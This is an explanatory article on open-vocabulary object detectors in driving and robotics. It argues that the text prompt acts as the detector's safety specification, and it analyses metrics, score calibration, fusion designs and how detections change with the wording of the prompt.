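# Open-vocabulary object detection in safety-critical systems: the text prompt as the specification of what must be detected

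## Detectors that look for what a text names

An object detector takes a camera frame and returns a list of the objects it finds. Each entry has a rectangle around one object, a class name, and a score for how well the name fits. Cars and robots plan their movements partly from these lists.

For most of the field's history, developers chose a list of classes before training, paid people to draw a rectangle around every example in thousands of images, and trained a network on the result. Such a detector, called closed-set, can report only the classes on that list. An open-vocabulary detector takes its class names as text when it runs. Each word or phrase is a prompt, and a deployed system's prompts together make up its vocabulary. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presented a model of this kind from Meta. Given a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", the model outlines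 every matching object in the picture. An engineer can make it look for something else by changing the prompt, without changing the model.

### One street, two detectors

A car's front camera shows a street. A person on a mobility scooter is crossing. A ladder has fallen off a van and lies in the lane. A life-size poster of a cyclist hangs on the side of a bus shelter.

Suppose the car carries a closed-set detector for the ten detection classes of nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The classes are car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, pedestrian, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic cone and barrier. The dataset also has labels for wheelchairs, personal mobility devices and debris, but a table in the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) maps all three to "void", which leaves them out of the detection task. They are also rare. The *data card nuScenes* lists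 503 boxes for wheelchairs, 395 for personal mobility and 3,016 for debris, against 208,240 for adult pedestrians. So this detector has no class for the scooter or the ladder. It may box the rider as a pedestrian or a motorcycle, since the rider looks a little like both. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) describes a detector trained on ten classes as "structurally incapable of reporting" an eleventh.

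An engineer can add "mobility scooter" and "ladder" to an open-vocabulary detector's prompts within an afternoon, without new labels or retraining. This helps only if the engineer thinks to include those objects and the model matches each phrase to the right object in the road.

Deniz and Koçyiğit ran SAM 3 on images from the nuScenes cameras. An early version of their system used the prompt "person" and detected figures on advertising billboards as well as people in the street. They changed the prompt to "pedestrian", which limited the detections to actual road users without any other change to the model.

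### Counting hits and misses

A box is the rectangle around an object, stored as four numbers, such as left edge at pixel 400, top edge at pixel 300, width 100 and height 100. Driving systems often need a three-dimensional box, with a position in metres and a heading, and usually get the distance from lidar, a laser scanner.

An evaluator judges a detector's box by comparing it with one that a human drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If a 100-by-100-pixel box is shifted sideways by 20 pixels, it shares 8,000 pixels with the original, out of 12,000 that the two cover together, so the IoU is 0.67. A 50-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.33. Many benchmarks require an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match. The nuScenes benchmark instead matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, with limits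 of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

A missed detection is an object that no box matches, such as the ladder that nobody put in the vocabulary, and a false detection is a box that matches no object, such as "cyclist" on the poster. If a box fits the right object poorly, with an IoU of 0.33 for example, the evaluator records both a false detection and a miss.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a street has ten pedestrians and the detector returns eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6.

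Both numbers depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a box. The supplement to *SearchAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding rare objects in driving images, gives an example similar to the street above. Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector, was given the prompt "Rollator", a wheeled walking frame. The walking frame scored below the threshold of 0.23 and the car in front scored 0.43, so the detector missed the rollator and reported the car as one. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because any threshold low enough to keep the walking frame would also keep the car.

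Average precision (AP) summarizes a detector's performance over all score thresholds. Suppose the test images contain two ladders, and the detector returns a box on one ladder with score 0.9, a box on a fence with 0.6, and a box on the second ladder with 0.4. As the threshold drops, precision is 1 when the detector finds the first ladder (recall 0.5) and two thirds when it finds the second (recall 1). AP averages precision over recall, giving about 0.83 here. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the classes.

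A good AP can mislead anyone who wants to know how a vehicle will behave, because a vehicle runs at one threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the system in the ladder example keeps the fence and loses the second ladder. When Deniz and Koçyiğit lowered their threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, the number of boxes rose from 143,012 to 277,291 and mAP improved by 0.031, with a larger gain of 0.067 in AP for pedestrians. But only 121,861 objects count in the benchmark, and each can match at most one box, so more than half of the 277,291 boxes match no counted object. These boxes have little effect on AP because they rank low, but a planner that braked for every box would brake for them too. Averaging over classes also hides large differences in performance. Deniz and Koçyiğit's lidar-based system reached an mAP of 0.298, but its AP was 0.637 for pedestrians and 0.009 for trailers, with the other eight classes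 in between.

### Offline and live use

Developers use open-vocabulary detectors both offline and live. Offline, the detector labels recorded data or searches it for rare cases. Live, it runs on the moving machine, and its detections change how the machine moves. A false detection of a ladder can waste some of a reviewer's time or produce a wrong label when the detector runs offline, but it can stop a vehicle in traffic when the detector runs live.

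*Scaling world understanding for autonomous systems without equivalent cost scaling* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how General Motors uses offline detection to search recordings from its test fleet. A detection model with a prompt written for driving draws boxes around objects such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. A second model turns each boxed patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. When an engineer types a query for a certain kind of debris, the software returns the patches whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A larger, more expensive model then examines only the clips selected by this search. An object that the first model fails to box has no patch of its own for a later query to find.

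Errors made by offline models can also reach the road through training data. Ho (2025), in *Omnitag, ML-Powered Multimodal Data Mining Framework*, writes that the robotaxi developer Motional uses powerful offline models to prepare datasets for the lighter models in its cars. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) gives an idea of how much accuracy can be lost this way, using everyday photographs. It compares ordinary detectors trained on labels from open-vocabulary models with a detector trained on human labels. For cars, the detector trained on human labels reached an AP of 0.537. With labels from Grounding DINO, raising the labelling threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the trained detector's AP from 0.515 to 0.329.

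Much of the other offline work is research. Najibi, Ji and colleagues (2023) generated 3D labels without human annotators in *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving*, an early paper from Waymo. Tempfli, Rivera and Lienkamp (2025) did the same in *VESPA*. On nuScenes, their AP was about 53 per cent for discovering objects and up to 46.5 per cent when the class also had to be right. *RefAV* (2026) supplies 10,000 written descriptions of driving scenarios to test whether a model can find them in recorded logs. Searching by text for rare things is still hard. On the 90 classes of *SearchAD*, the best of eight text-based methods reached a mean AP of 14 per cent, with AP measuring how well whole images, not boxes, are ranked.

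The clearest example in a commercial product is Spot, the four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells for factories and substations. Spot builds a 3D map from its stereo cameras and uses it to plan its steps. According to McDonald and Yu's *Put It in Context with Visual Foundation Models*, the map misses thin wires, barely registers glass doors, and makes a wheeled cart look like a stable platform to step on. The company therefore added a detector that accepts text or example images as prompts. Since software release 4.1, customers' robots with the required on-board computer have detected carts, wires and ladders and changed their paths around them.

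NVIDIA offers the parts for similar systems. In the documentation for *isaac_ros_grounding_dino*, it shows developers how to run Grounding DINO on a live camera and change the prompt with a single command while it runs. It also advises them to train a closed-set detector for their own objects if speed is critical. In the laboratory, *Decide Before You Move* (2026) used SAM 3 on a mobile robot that had to find and approach objects such as a "tray with fruits", and the robot succeeded in 13 of 15 trials. In one failure, the target was another robot standing on the floor far from any furniture, and the searching robot never pointed its camera there, so SAM 3 could not have detected the target with any prompt.

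No public document appears to describe a production car that brakes or steers on the output of a text-prompted detector. Waymo's paper is research, and so is a detector from Waabi, a self-driving developer, that uses image features from an open-vocabulary model to find rare classes such as debris. Speed is probably part of the reason. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre processor, and each additional prompt adds computation. With thirteen prompts and six cameras, Deniz and Koçyiğit processed 6,019 sets of images in about an hour on one H200. That is fewer than two sets a second, while the lidar on the same car turns twenty times a second. Smaller models are closing this gap, and *YOLOE-26* (2026) evaluates one intended for real-time use on modest hardware.

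### Why the prompt is a specification

A specification states what a component must do, so that others can build on the component and check it. A prompted detector's vocabulary forms much of its specification, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The text prompt determines which objects the planning software can treat as a particular kind of thing. Najibi and colleagues note that motion planning deliberately includes safety rules for each category of road user. In *Hazard Avoidance*, Boston Dynamics' developer documentation for its Spot robot, developers assign a reaction type to every detected object. The robot must not move any part of its body over or under a ladder. It may step over a wire on the floor but not on it, and it should walk around a puddle if it can. Developers can also attach a text label such as "spill", but the label is only a debugging aid and doesn't affect the robot's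 behaviour. Somebody therefore has to connect each prompt to a reaction in advance, and an object that no prompt names gets no reaction of its own.

An object that the prompt doesn't name may still show up as an obstacle. Lidar will return points from a person on a mobility scooter whatever the vocabulary contains, and a sensible planner will avoid them. But if the detector hasn't identified the person, the planner can't apply the extra caution its designers reserved for people with limited mobility. A ladder lying flat may also have too little height for lidar to pick out easily. In robotics, the operator often chooses the words during the mission. Nwankwo, Alaran and colleagues (2026) write in *Pro-Bench* that the operator's prompt then "dynamically determines the perception objective".

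The vocabulary also has to convey what each class means, whereas a class in a closed-set detector usually has a written definition. The annotation table for *Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset of traffic scenes, defines "Pedestrian" as people who walk or run and puts electric scooters and segways in a separate class. The labelling rules of SearchAD are more detailed. They include positive and negative examples and specify that a ball on a poster does not count as a ball. A model trained on thousands of such labels learns these definitions imperfectly, but anyone who disputes a detection can look up what the developers meant.

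Nobody has written such a page for "pedestrian" as a prompt, at least not one that the detector follows. The model learns the boundary of the word from its training images and phrases, and applies it to regions of an image by learned similarity. Carion and colleagues call the task "intrinsically ambiguous" when any noun phrase is allowed, since a mouse may be an animal or a device and a mirror may or may not include its frame. The makers of a closed vocabulary, by contrast, can curate the list and define each class. An engineer also cannot simply paste the definition into the prompt. SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases. Of the 16 model configurations that Nwankwo and colleagues tested, some of which accept longer text, ten did best with a short category label and only one with a free description. Example images can help show what the engineer means, but they do not provide a rule either.

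So the engineer learns what a prompt means by running it, as Deniz and Koçyiğit did with "person". They also found that "construction vehicle" described excavators and bulldozers poorly, so they added "excavator" and "bulldozer" as separate prompts. Their final list has thirteen entries and is the system's only source of information about categories.

Safety engineers would begin with the hazard, a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car that keeps its speed towards the person on the scooter. Boston Dynamics uses "hazard" for the object to avoid, and says its function "is not a safety system". Which hazards matter depends on the operational design domain, the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic for which the developer built the system. A robot on a building site needs "ladder" in its vocabulary more than one in a hospital corridor does. The developer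 must then make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. With a prompted detector, test results for the prompt "person" are not evidence about the prompt "pedestrian", even though the model file is the same.

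## How a detector turns words into boxes

The final layer of a closed-set detector holds one vector, a list of several hundred numbers, for each class it can report. Training sets these numbers, and then they stay fixed. OWL-ViT, the detector introduced in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2022), instead uses vectors that a text encoder computes from the class names, so a new prompt gives it a new final layer.

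### From a prompt to a score

OWL-ViT's text encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. The encoder is a transformer, a type of network that repeatedly updates each vector using the others. The last token's final vector represents the whole prompt.

The image encoder is also a transformer, but it works on square patches of the image. An image of 768 by 768 pixels has 576 patches if each is 32 pixels wide. The model computes one box and one region vector from each patch's final vector, and the region vector describes what the box contains. It does this for all 576 patches whatever the prompt is, so the prompt affects the scores of the boxes but not their positions.

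The model then compares each region vector $v$ with the text vector $t$. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96.

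An image and a text that belong together usually have a similarity well below the maximum of 1. The makers of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, discarded only the pairs with a similarity below 0.3 (Qu and Xie, 2025, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*). The similarities for a right name and a wrong one can differ by only a few hundredths, so the model magnifies them before turning them into scores between 0 and 1.

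Finally, the system drops every box that scores below the confidence threshold. In an example from *LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026), OWL-ViT proposed the same box around a person for two prompts, but scored it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". A threshold of 0.10 therefore kept the box only for "person".

### When scores compete

There are two common ways to turn similarities into scores. Softmax takes one region's similarities with all $n$ prompts in the list and converts them into shares that add up to 1:

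$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. CLIP, the image-text model behind many of these detectors, learns its temperature during training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, started the temperature at 0.07 and did not let it fall below 0.01.

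In this example with invented numbers, a region of a street image shows a person in a wheelchair, and the vocabulary contains "pedestrian" and "statue". The region's similarity is 0.28 with "pedestrian" and 0.26 with "statue". At a temperature of 0.01, softmax gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.88. (At 0.07, the score would be 0.57.) An engineer then adds "person in wheelchair", which has a similarity of 0.29. The score for "pedestrian" falls to 0.26, below a threshold of 0.3, though the image is unchanged.

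The detector still outputs the box under its new name, with a score of 0.71. This is harmless if someone has also connected the new name to a reaction in the planner. If the engineer had instead added three rewordings of "pedestrian", each with a similarity of 0.28, the four names would share the total almost equally, at 0.24 each, and the person would disappear from the output.

The alternative is a sigmoid, which scores each name separately:

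$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(s-b)}}$$

The model learns the scale $a$ and the shift $b$ in training. No other name appears in the formula, so a longer list cannot change the result. With $a = 100$ and $b = 0.27$, also invented, the example looks like this:

| Prompt | Similarity | Softmax, two prompts | Softmax, three prompts | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
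| statue | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| person in wheelchair | 0.29 | not in list | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Now both correct names clear the threshold, and later software has to recognize that the two detections are one person.

CLIP uses softmax when it classifies whole images. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (Munim, Saiem and Adnan, 2026) explains that FC-CLIP, a model that labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, also uses softmax. OWL-ViT uses a sigmoid with a learned scale and shift (*Video OWL-ViT*, 2023). Minderer and colleagues chose the sigmoid because an object in their training data can have several correct labels at once. Grounding DINO's training also treats each score as a separate yes-or-no question. SAM 3 takes one phrase at a time. It gives each candidate region a yes-or-no score for that phrase, then multiplies that score by another for whether the phrase applies anywhere in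 the image.

Even with independent scoring at the last step, the rest of the list can still affect the score for "pedestrian" if the region vector was computed using the list.

### Late fusion

OWL-ViT processes text and images separately and compares them only at the final step, a design called late fusion. A developer can therefore encode a vocabulary once, store the vectors and reuse them on every frame. Each extra name adds little more than another round of multiplications. Minderer and colleagues ran 1,203 names on every image of one benchmark. OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, also uses late fusion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, removed names from OWLv2's text input and confirmed that its visual features and its scores for the remaining names stayed the same.

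YOLO-World, a detector built for speed, also encodes its text in advance. According to *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026), it stores the resulting vectors as an "offline vocabulary" and uses them both in the final comparison and in the neck, the middle part of the network, which combines image features. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) describes how developers can fold the vocabulary into the neck's weights so that the detector runs in real time.

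Storing a vocabulary in advance doesn't guarantee that the detector scores each name independently. Zhang and colleagues found that removing one name changed YOLO-World's scores for other names, even with the boxes held fixed. Once a developer has folded the vocabulary into the weights, any change to the list produces a different network, which a safety engineer would have reason to treat as a new version of the component.

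### Early fusion

Grounding DINO mixes text and image throughout, a design that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) call "tight fusion". It joins all the object names into one text of at most 256 tokens, and the language model BERT turns each token into a vector. Masks stop the tokens of one name from exchanging information with those of another.

Six layers then pass information from the text to the image vectors and back. Next, the model compares the image vectors, usually more than 10,000, with all the text tokens and keeps the 900 vectors that most closely match any one token. These 900 candidates go through six more layers, which each draw on the image and the text again. The model then computes the final boxes and compares each candidate with each token. The prompt can therefore affect which candidates the model keeps, where it places the boxes and how it scores them.

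A class name with several tokens gets one score per token, and the software has to combine them. *ReferDINO* (2025), a video model built on Grounding DINO, takes the highest. *SL-Ground* (2026) instead gives each class a single vector from the start.

With early fusion, a developer can save BERT's output for a fixed list of names, but everything after it depends on the current image and has to run again for each frame. The software splits a list longer than 256 tokens into chunks and repeats the image computation for each one, so names can influence each other only if they are in the same chunk.

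SAM 3 (Carion et al.) also fuses text and image early, but with only one phrase at a time. It encodes the image without the text, then runs the fusion and decoding stages for that phrase. A vocabulary of thirteen prompts therefore needs thirteen runs of those later stages, but no prompt can affect the results for another.

### How one name changes the detections of another

Liu and colleagues wrote that their masks eliminate "the influence between different category names", which is true only inside the text encoder. Every name still reaches the image vectors and can affect the other names' scores through them.

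Zhang and colleagues measured how the names in the prompt affect accuracy on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs with 80 classes. They scored the large version of Grounding DINO on eight classes per image, once with all 80 names in the prompt and once with only those eight. The shorter prompt lowered AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 72.0 to 55.8. In one photograph, the model labeled a vase a "bowl" with a score of 0.294. The false bowl disappeared when the researchers added seven names for other things in the scene, although the model still could not report any of the added names.

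Adding the names of objects in the picture recovered 12.4 points, while adding the same number of names for absent objects recovered 0.65. Zhang and colleagues also removed an object's own name from a late stage of the model and left everything else unchanged. This made a wrong label 15.8 percentage points more likely to cover the object than removing the name of an absent object did.

The explanation lies in attention, the operation by which a candidate region takes in information from the text. Its output is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens in the prompt. If $A$ is the average for the existing names, $B$ is the average for the added names, and the added names take a share $m$ of the attention, the new output is

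$$A' = (1-m)A + mB$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the existing names push a vase's "bowl" score up by 0.4. Adding the word "vase", which takes a quarter of the attention and pushes the score down by 0.2, makes the total push 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.25. A filler word with the same share of attention and an upward push of 0.3 would make the total 0.375. The effect of an added name therefore depends on both its share of attention and the direction of its contribution. On the large Grounding DINO, a prediction based on both had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the measured changes in score.

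Because direction matters, adding a name can also make detection worse. For example, names related to trains can lower the score of a real train. Zhang and colleagues used these findings to build a correction that needs no training. CLIP selects eight likely names for the image from a list of 1,203, a filter removes those too close in meaning to the queried classes, and the rest are added to the prompt as context that the detector cannot report. This recovered 79 per cent of the loss. When the prompt already contained all 80 names, the same correction lowered performance by 2.3 points.

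These are household and street photographs, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on driving data. The result still matters for how engineers maintain a vocabulary. If an engineer deleted "statue" and "billboard" from a Grounding DINO prompt because the planner has no use for them, detection of "pedestrian" could get worse. The effect varies between models. Two smaller detectors that use text in their visual processing, HDINO-T and OV-DEIM-S, did no worse with the short prompt. Prompt length can also change how models rank, since LLMDet, a relative of Grounding DINO, beat the detector WeDetect with the full list but lost to it with eight names.

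Adding names to the vocabulary can also make a tested threshold unreliable. Munim and colleagues studied this in models that label pixels. With 150 names in the vocabulary, they used a statistical method to choose a threshold at which the model would leave out the correct label for at most 10 per cent of pixels on average. When the vocabulary grew to 845 names, the same threshold left out the correct label for 13.8 to 15.4 per cent of pixels in FC-CLIP and in CAT-Seg, which keeps only the 256 best-scoring names in each part of an image. The outputs showed little sign of the problem. A third model, SED, instead returned far more possible labels per pixel than it needed.

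Detectors did better in the same study. Three versions of Grounding DINO still met their target when the list grew from 80 to 1,204 names. Munim and colleagues also modified the detectors so that each name's score depends only on the image, the name and a fixed reference list. This made them about six times faster on long lists, but the share of objects from the added classes that they identified correctly fell from 24 to 34 per cent down to 15 to 17 per cent.

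### Where the vectors come from

A text vector is useful only if it lies close to the vectors of the right image regions. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP to match images with texts, using 400 million pairs from the web that did not mark which part of an image a word referred to. In each training step, the model computed the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. The training procedure then adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion false ones.

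OWL-ViT starts from encoders with this kind of training, then learns to place boxes by training on about two million labelled images. *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* (2026) reports that, for OWLv2, the developers used OWL-ViT to draw boxes on web images and trained the new model on about two billion of them. *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025) says the labels for those boxes were sequences of words from the captions. Grounding DINO instead uses BERT for the text and trains on a mixture of detection data, phrases matched to regions, and captions.

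A name's frequency on the web matters because each caption that contains it gives training another chance to adjust its vector, and a common word like "car" appears in far more captions than a rare one like "rollator". Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in the training data of CLIP models and image generators. Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency raised accuracy by about the same amount. The pattern held after they removed the training images most similar to the test images.

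A name's usual company matters as well. A caption describes a whole picture, and if "pedestrian" mostly accompanies pictures of crossings and pavements, then features of crossings and pavements help the model pick the right caption. Training has no reason to keep them out of the vector. Qu and Xie measured the effect with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would by chance:

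$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Researchers generated 200,000 images that each paired an object with something else, then used CLIP to identify the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the most usual 5 per cent of pairings than for the least usual 5 per cent. The measure of how usual a pairing is corrects for how common each word is, so the rarity of individual words alone cannot explain the gap. Pasting a small picture of something rarely paired with the object into a real photograph lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. Using a much larger model narrowed the gap only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

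Both CLIP studies tested whole images. Training on boxes teaches a detector to match names to regions, which may reduce the influence of the surroundings, but neither study measured this effect.

### Models that write boxes as text

Multimodal language models, which take images and text and produce text, can also detect objects, but they work quite differently. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents one with four billion parameters, built by a team that includes the Chinese carmaker XPeng. The model writes the name of each object followed by the coordinates of its box, using a thousand special tokens for the numbers 0 to 999. If those numbers span the width of a 1,920-pixel image, each step is about two pixels. For a category that is not in the image, the model writes "None".

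The answer contains no ready-made similarity score for each region to compare with a confidence threshold, so an engineer who would accept more false detections to get fewer misses needs another way to make that trade. Most such models also write one token at a time, which makes crowded scenes slow and lets each box depend on the boxes before it. Yu and colleagues trained a version that fills in blocks of 32 tokens in parallel. It ran more than twice as fast, but averaged 61.8 per cent over 30 benchmarks, against 72.4 for the version that writes in sequence. A combined mode, which drafts in parallel and checks the draft in sequence, was 4.5 times as fast on COCO and lost less than one point.

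The list of names affects these models too. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL, an older model of this type, either 8 or 80 names before each image, and in both cases allowed it to answer only with the same eight. The longer list lowered F1, which combines precision and recall in one number, from 37.5 to 28.3. It slightly improved the model's internal representation of the image, but harmed the model much more when it wrote its answer. Shortening the list therefore improved this model, although it lowered Grounding DINO's AP by 16 points.

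## When equivalent wordings give different detections

Two prompts are equivalent if they should pick out exactly the same objects, and ideally a detector would return the same boxes for both. But a text encoder gives equivalent words such as "bike" and "bicycle" different vectors, so a detector's scores for them can differ.

Thakur and Singhal built LexiDet-OVD to measure how much detections differ between equivalent wordings of a prompt. They changed only the prompt and kept the images, the human-drawn boxes, the model and the threshold fixed.

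### Which prompts count as equivalent

For the class bicycle, the benchmark treats "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle" as equivalent. It classifies "small bicycle" and "bicycle on the road" as conditional, because whether they fit depends on the image. "Vehicle" is a broad prompt. A detector that boxes a bus for "vehicle" is correct, but its score falls if the evaluator accepts only bicycles. When Thakur and Singhal scored broad prompts this way, OWLv2's AP on COCO fell from 78.7 to 29.9, which is expected because the prompts no longer specify the same objects. The main results therefore include only equivalent prompts.

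People don't easily agree on which wordings are equivalent. Two raters each judged the 313 prompts first labelled as equivalent in the benchmark. They agreed on 70.6 per cent of them, and chance alone would have produced 70.7 per cent agreement. Both called most of the prompts equivalent, but they hardly ever chose the same exceptions. Some of the doubts were reasonable, since five prompts for COCO's computer mouse could also refer to the animal.

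### The size of the gap

Thakur and Singhal tested 30 classes from COCO on 800 images, with about six equivalent prompts per class. They tested another 30 classes, with four prompts each, on 1,000 images from LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, many of them rare. They prompted a detector for a class only on images that contain it, so the main results leave out false detections of absent objects.

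Let $A_{c,p}$ be the AP for class $c$ with prompt $p$, at an IoU of 0.5. The gap for the class is the difference between its best and worst prompts:

$$G_c = \max_p A_{c,p} - \min_p A_{c,p}$$

The tail average is the mean over the worst fifth of the prompts, rounded up to a whole number of prompts. Suppose six prompts for one class have APs of 80, 78, 77, 74, 60 and 45. The mean is 69, the gap is 35, and the tail average is 52.5, the mean of the lowest two. With only four prompts, as on LVIS, the tail average is the worst score. The table gives each measure averaged over the 30 classes.

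| Dataset | Detector | Mean | Worst | Tail average | Best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Grounding DINO | 75.2 | 60.4 | 65.7 | 83.8 | 23.4 |
| COCO | OWL-ViT | 62.6 | 47.9 | 53.8 | 67.7 | 19.8 |
| COCO | OWLv2 | 78.7 | 74.8 | 76.6 | 80.2 | 5.3 |
| COCO | YOLO-World | 75.8 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 6.6 |
| LVIS | Grounding DINO | 51.6 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 64.9 | 29.9 |
| LVIS | OWL-ViT | 39.8 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 44.5 | 12.2 |
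| LVIS | OWLv2 | 71.6 | 68.7 | 68.7 | 73.8 | 5.1 |
| LVIS | YOLO-World | 49.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 55.6 | 13.0 |

Grounding DINO and YOLO-World have almost the same mean AP on COCO, but Grounding DINO's gap is more than three times as large, a difference that comparing mean AP alone would miss.

The gap overstates the effect of a typical change in wording, because it compares the extremes and tends to grow as more prompts are added. When Thakur and Singhal drew two equivalent prompts per class at random, the average difference was 9.5 points on COCO and 16.8 on LVIS for Grounding DINO, and 1.9 and 2.7 for OWLv2.

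The raters' disagreement affects some detectors more than others. When only the prompts that both raters initially accepted are used, Grounding DINO's COCO gap falls only from 23.4 to 22.4, while OWL-ViT's falls from 19.8 to 7.7. Plurals seem to account for much of OWL-ViT's gap. Its AP on COCO was 62.3 with the class name and 46.9 with the plural.

Averages over 30 classes also hide large gaps for the classes that matter most on a road. Grounding DINO's largest gaps on COCO included traffic light (48.8 points), car (47.4) and person (38.4). Even OWLv2 had a gap of 20 points for traffic light. The largest gap overall was YOLO-World's 73.3 points for stepladder on LVIS, but that figure comes from five images.

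OWLv2 may well be so much steadier because it was trained on web captions, which describe the same objects in many more wordings. The stage at which it combines text with the image can't be the whole explanation, because OWL-ViT also uses late fusion and has a large gap on COCO. The versions tested differ in other ways too, such as image patch size, and the benchmark was not designed to separate these causes.

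### One box, two scores

OWL-ViT scored the same box in a photograph of a food truck 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". AP can miss this kind of failure. Suppose a set of test images contains three people and a lamp post. With the prompt "person", the people score 0.60, 0.40 and 0.199, and the lamp post scores 0.05. With "human", every score falls in the same proportion as in the photograph, to 0.26, 0.17, 0.087 and 0.02. The people still rank above the lamp post, so AP is a perfect 1 for both prompts. But at a threshold of 0.10, the detector finds all three people with "person" and only two with "human".

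Thakur and Singhal computed AP with a threshold of 0.001, which keeps nearly every box, so the gaps in the table come from changes in the boxes' ranking and position. A system with a higher threshold can lose more objects, because a change of wording can push their scores below it. A threshold of 0.08 would recover the person at the food truck. An engineer who changes a prompt should therefore expect to reset the threshold and, if it is lower, to check what else it lets through.

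Scores vary a good deal across equivalent prompts. On COCO, the standard deviation of one object's score was typically about 0.13 for Grounding DINO, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World, and 0.05 for OWLv2. Even OWLv2 has bad cases. In one photograph, it proposed the same box around a dining table for three wordings, but only "dining tables" scored above 0.10.

Wording can also change which box the system reports. OWL-ViT computes its boxes without the text, but a different box may score highest when the prompt is reworded. For a partly hidden bed, its boxes for two equivalent prompts had an IoU of only 0.32 with each other, although both matched the bed well enough to count as correct. A robot planning to pass the end of the bed would get a different position for that end depending on which prompt was used.

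False detections also depend on wording. In a small trial on 100 images, Thakur and Singhal prompted OWL-ViT only with classes absent from the image. Of the 2,799 image-class pairs, 176 produced a false detection with some wordings but not with others.

### Longer prompts on robot images

Nwankwo and colleagues built Pro-Bench from more than 13,000 frames recorded by robots in tunnels, industrial sites, buildings, woodland and streets, whereas COCO and LVIS consist of photographs from the web. They tested 16 model configurations, some of which are different sizes of the same model. Each of the 515 queries has three wordings. The original is something an operator might say, such as "a tunnel ventilation fan on the ceiling". The second keeps only the category, "ventilation fan", and the third puts "a photo of" before the original.

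With the original queries, SAM 3 reached an mAP of 0.417. Adding "a photo of" lowered it to 0.044. The score of the large version of OWLv2 barely changed, from 0.567 without the phrase to 0.569 with it.

Even without a template, many of Pro-Bench's original queries go beyond the simple noun phrases that SAM 3 accepts, and the model card by Carion and colleagues lists complex text queries as unsupported. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 also failed on short prompts, finding nothing in any test image when "a photo of a" was added before a plain class name. SAM 3 scores whether the phrase applies anywhere in the image, and the template may have pushed that score close to zero, which would remove every box.

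An engineer could easily type "a photo of a" before a class name. CLIP's users often do this because it can improve classification, but its effect on Grounding DINO is hard to predict. On Pro-Bench, the phrase raised the small version's mAP from 0.055 to 0.124. In Thakur and Singhal's test on LVIS, it lowered the small version's AP from 62.3 with the plain class name to 35.5. The two tests used different images and different text inside the template, so an engineer can't predict from either result what would happen on a new robot.

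Results from Pro-Bench's short prompts call for more caution because the prompts leave information out. If "a tunnel exit door ahead of the sandy path" becomes "door" and the tunnel has two doors, the detector should return different detections. SAM 3's improvement from 0.417 to 0.440 with the short prompts is therefore weak evidence of instability.

To deal with this, Nwankwo and colleagues checked which rewordings still referred to the same object and used only those for a second measure, prompt-consistent recall. It is the share of objects that the detector finds with every wording:

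$$\mathrm{PCR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{k} r_i^{(k)}$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if the detector finds object $i$ with wording $k$, and 0 otherwise. A single miss makes the product zero, so a ventilation fan that the detector finds with two wordings but misses with the third adds nothing.

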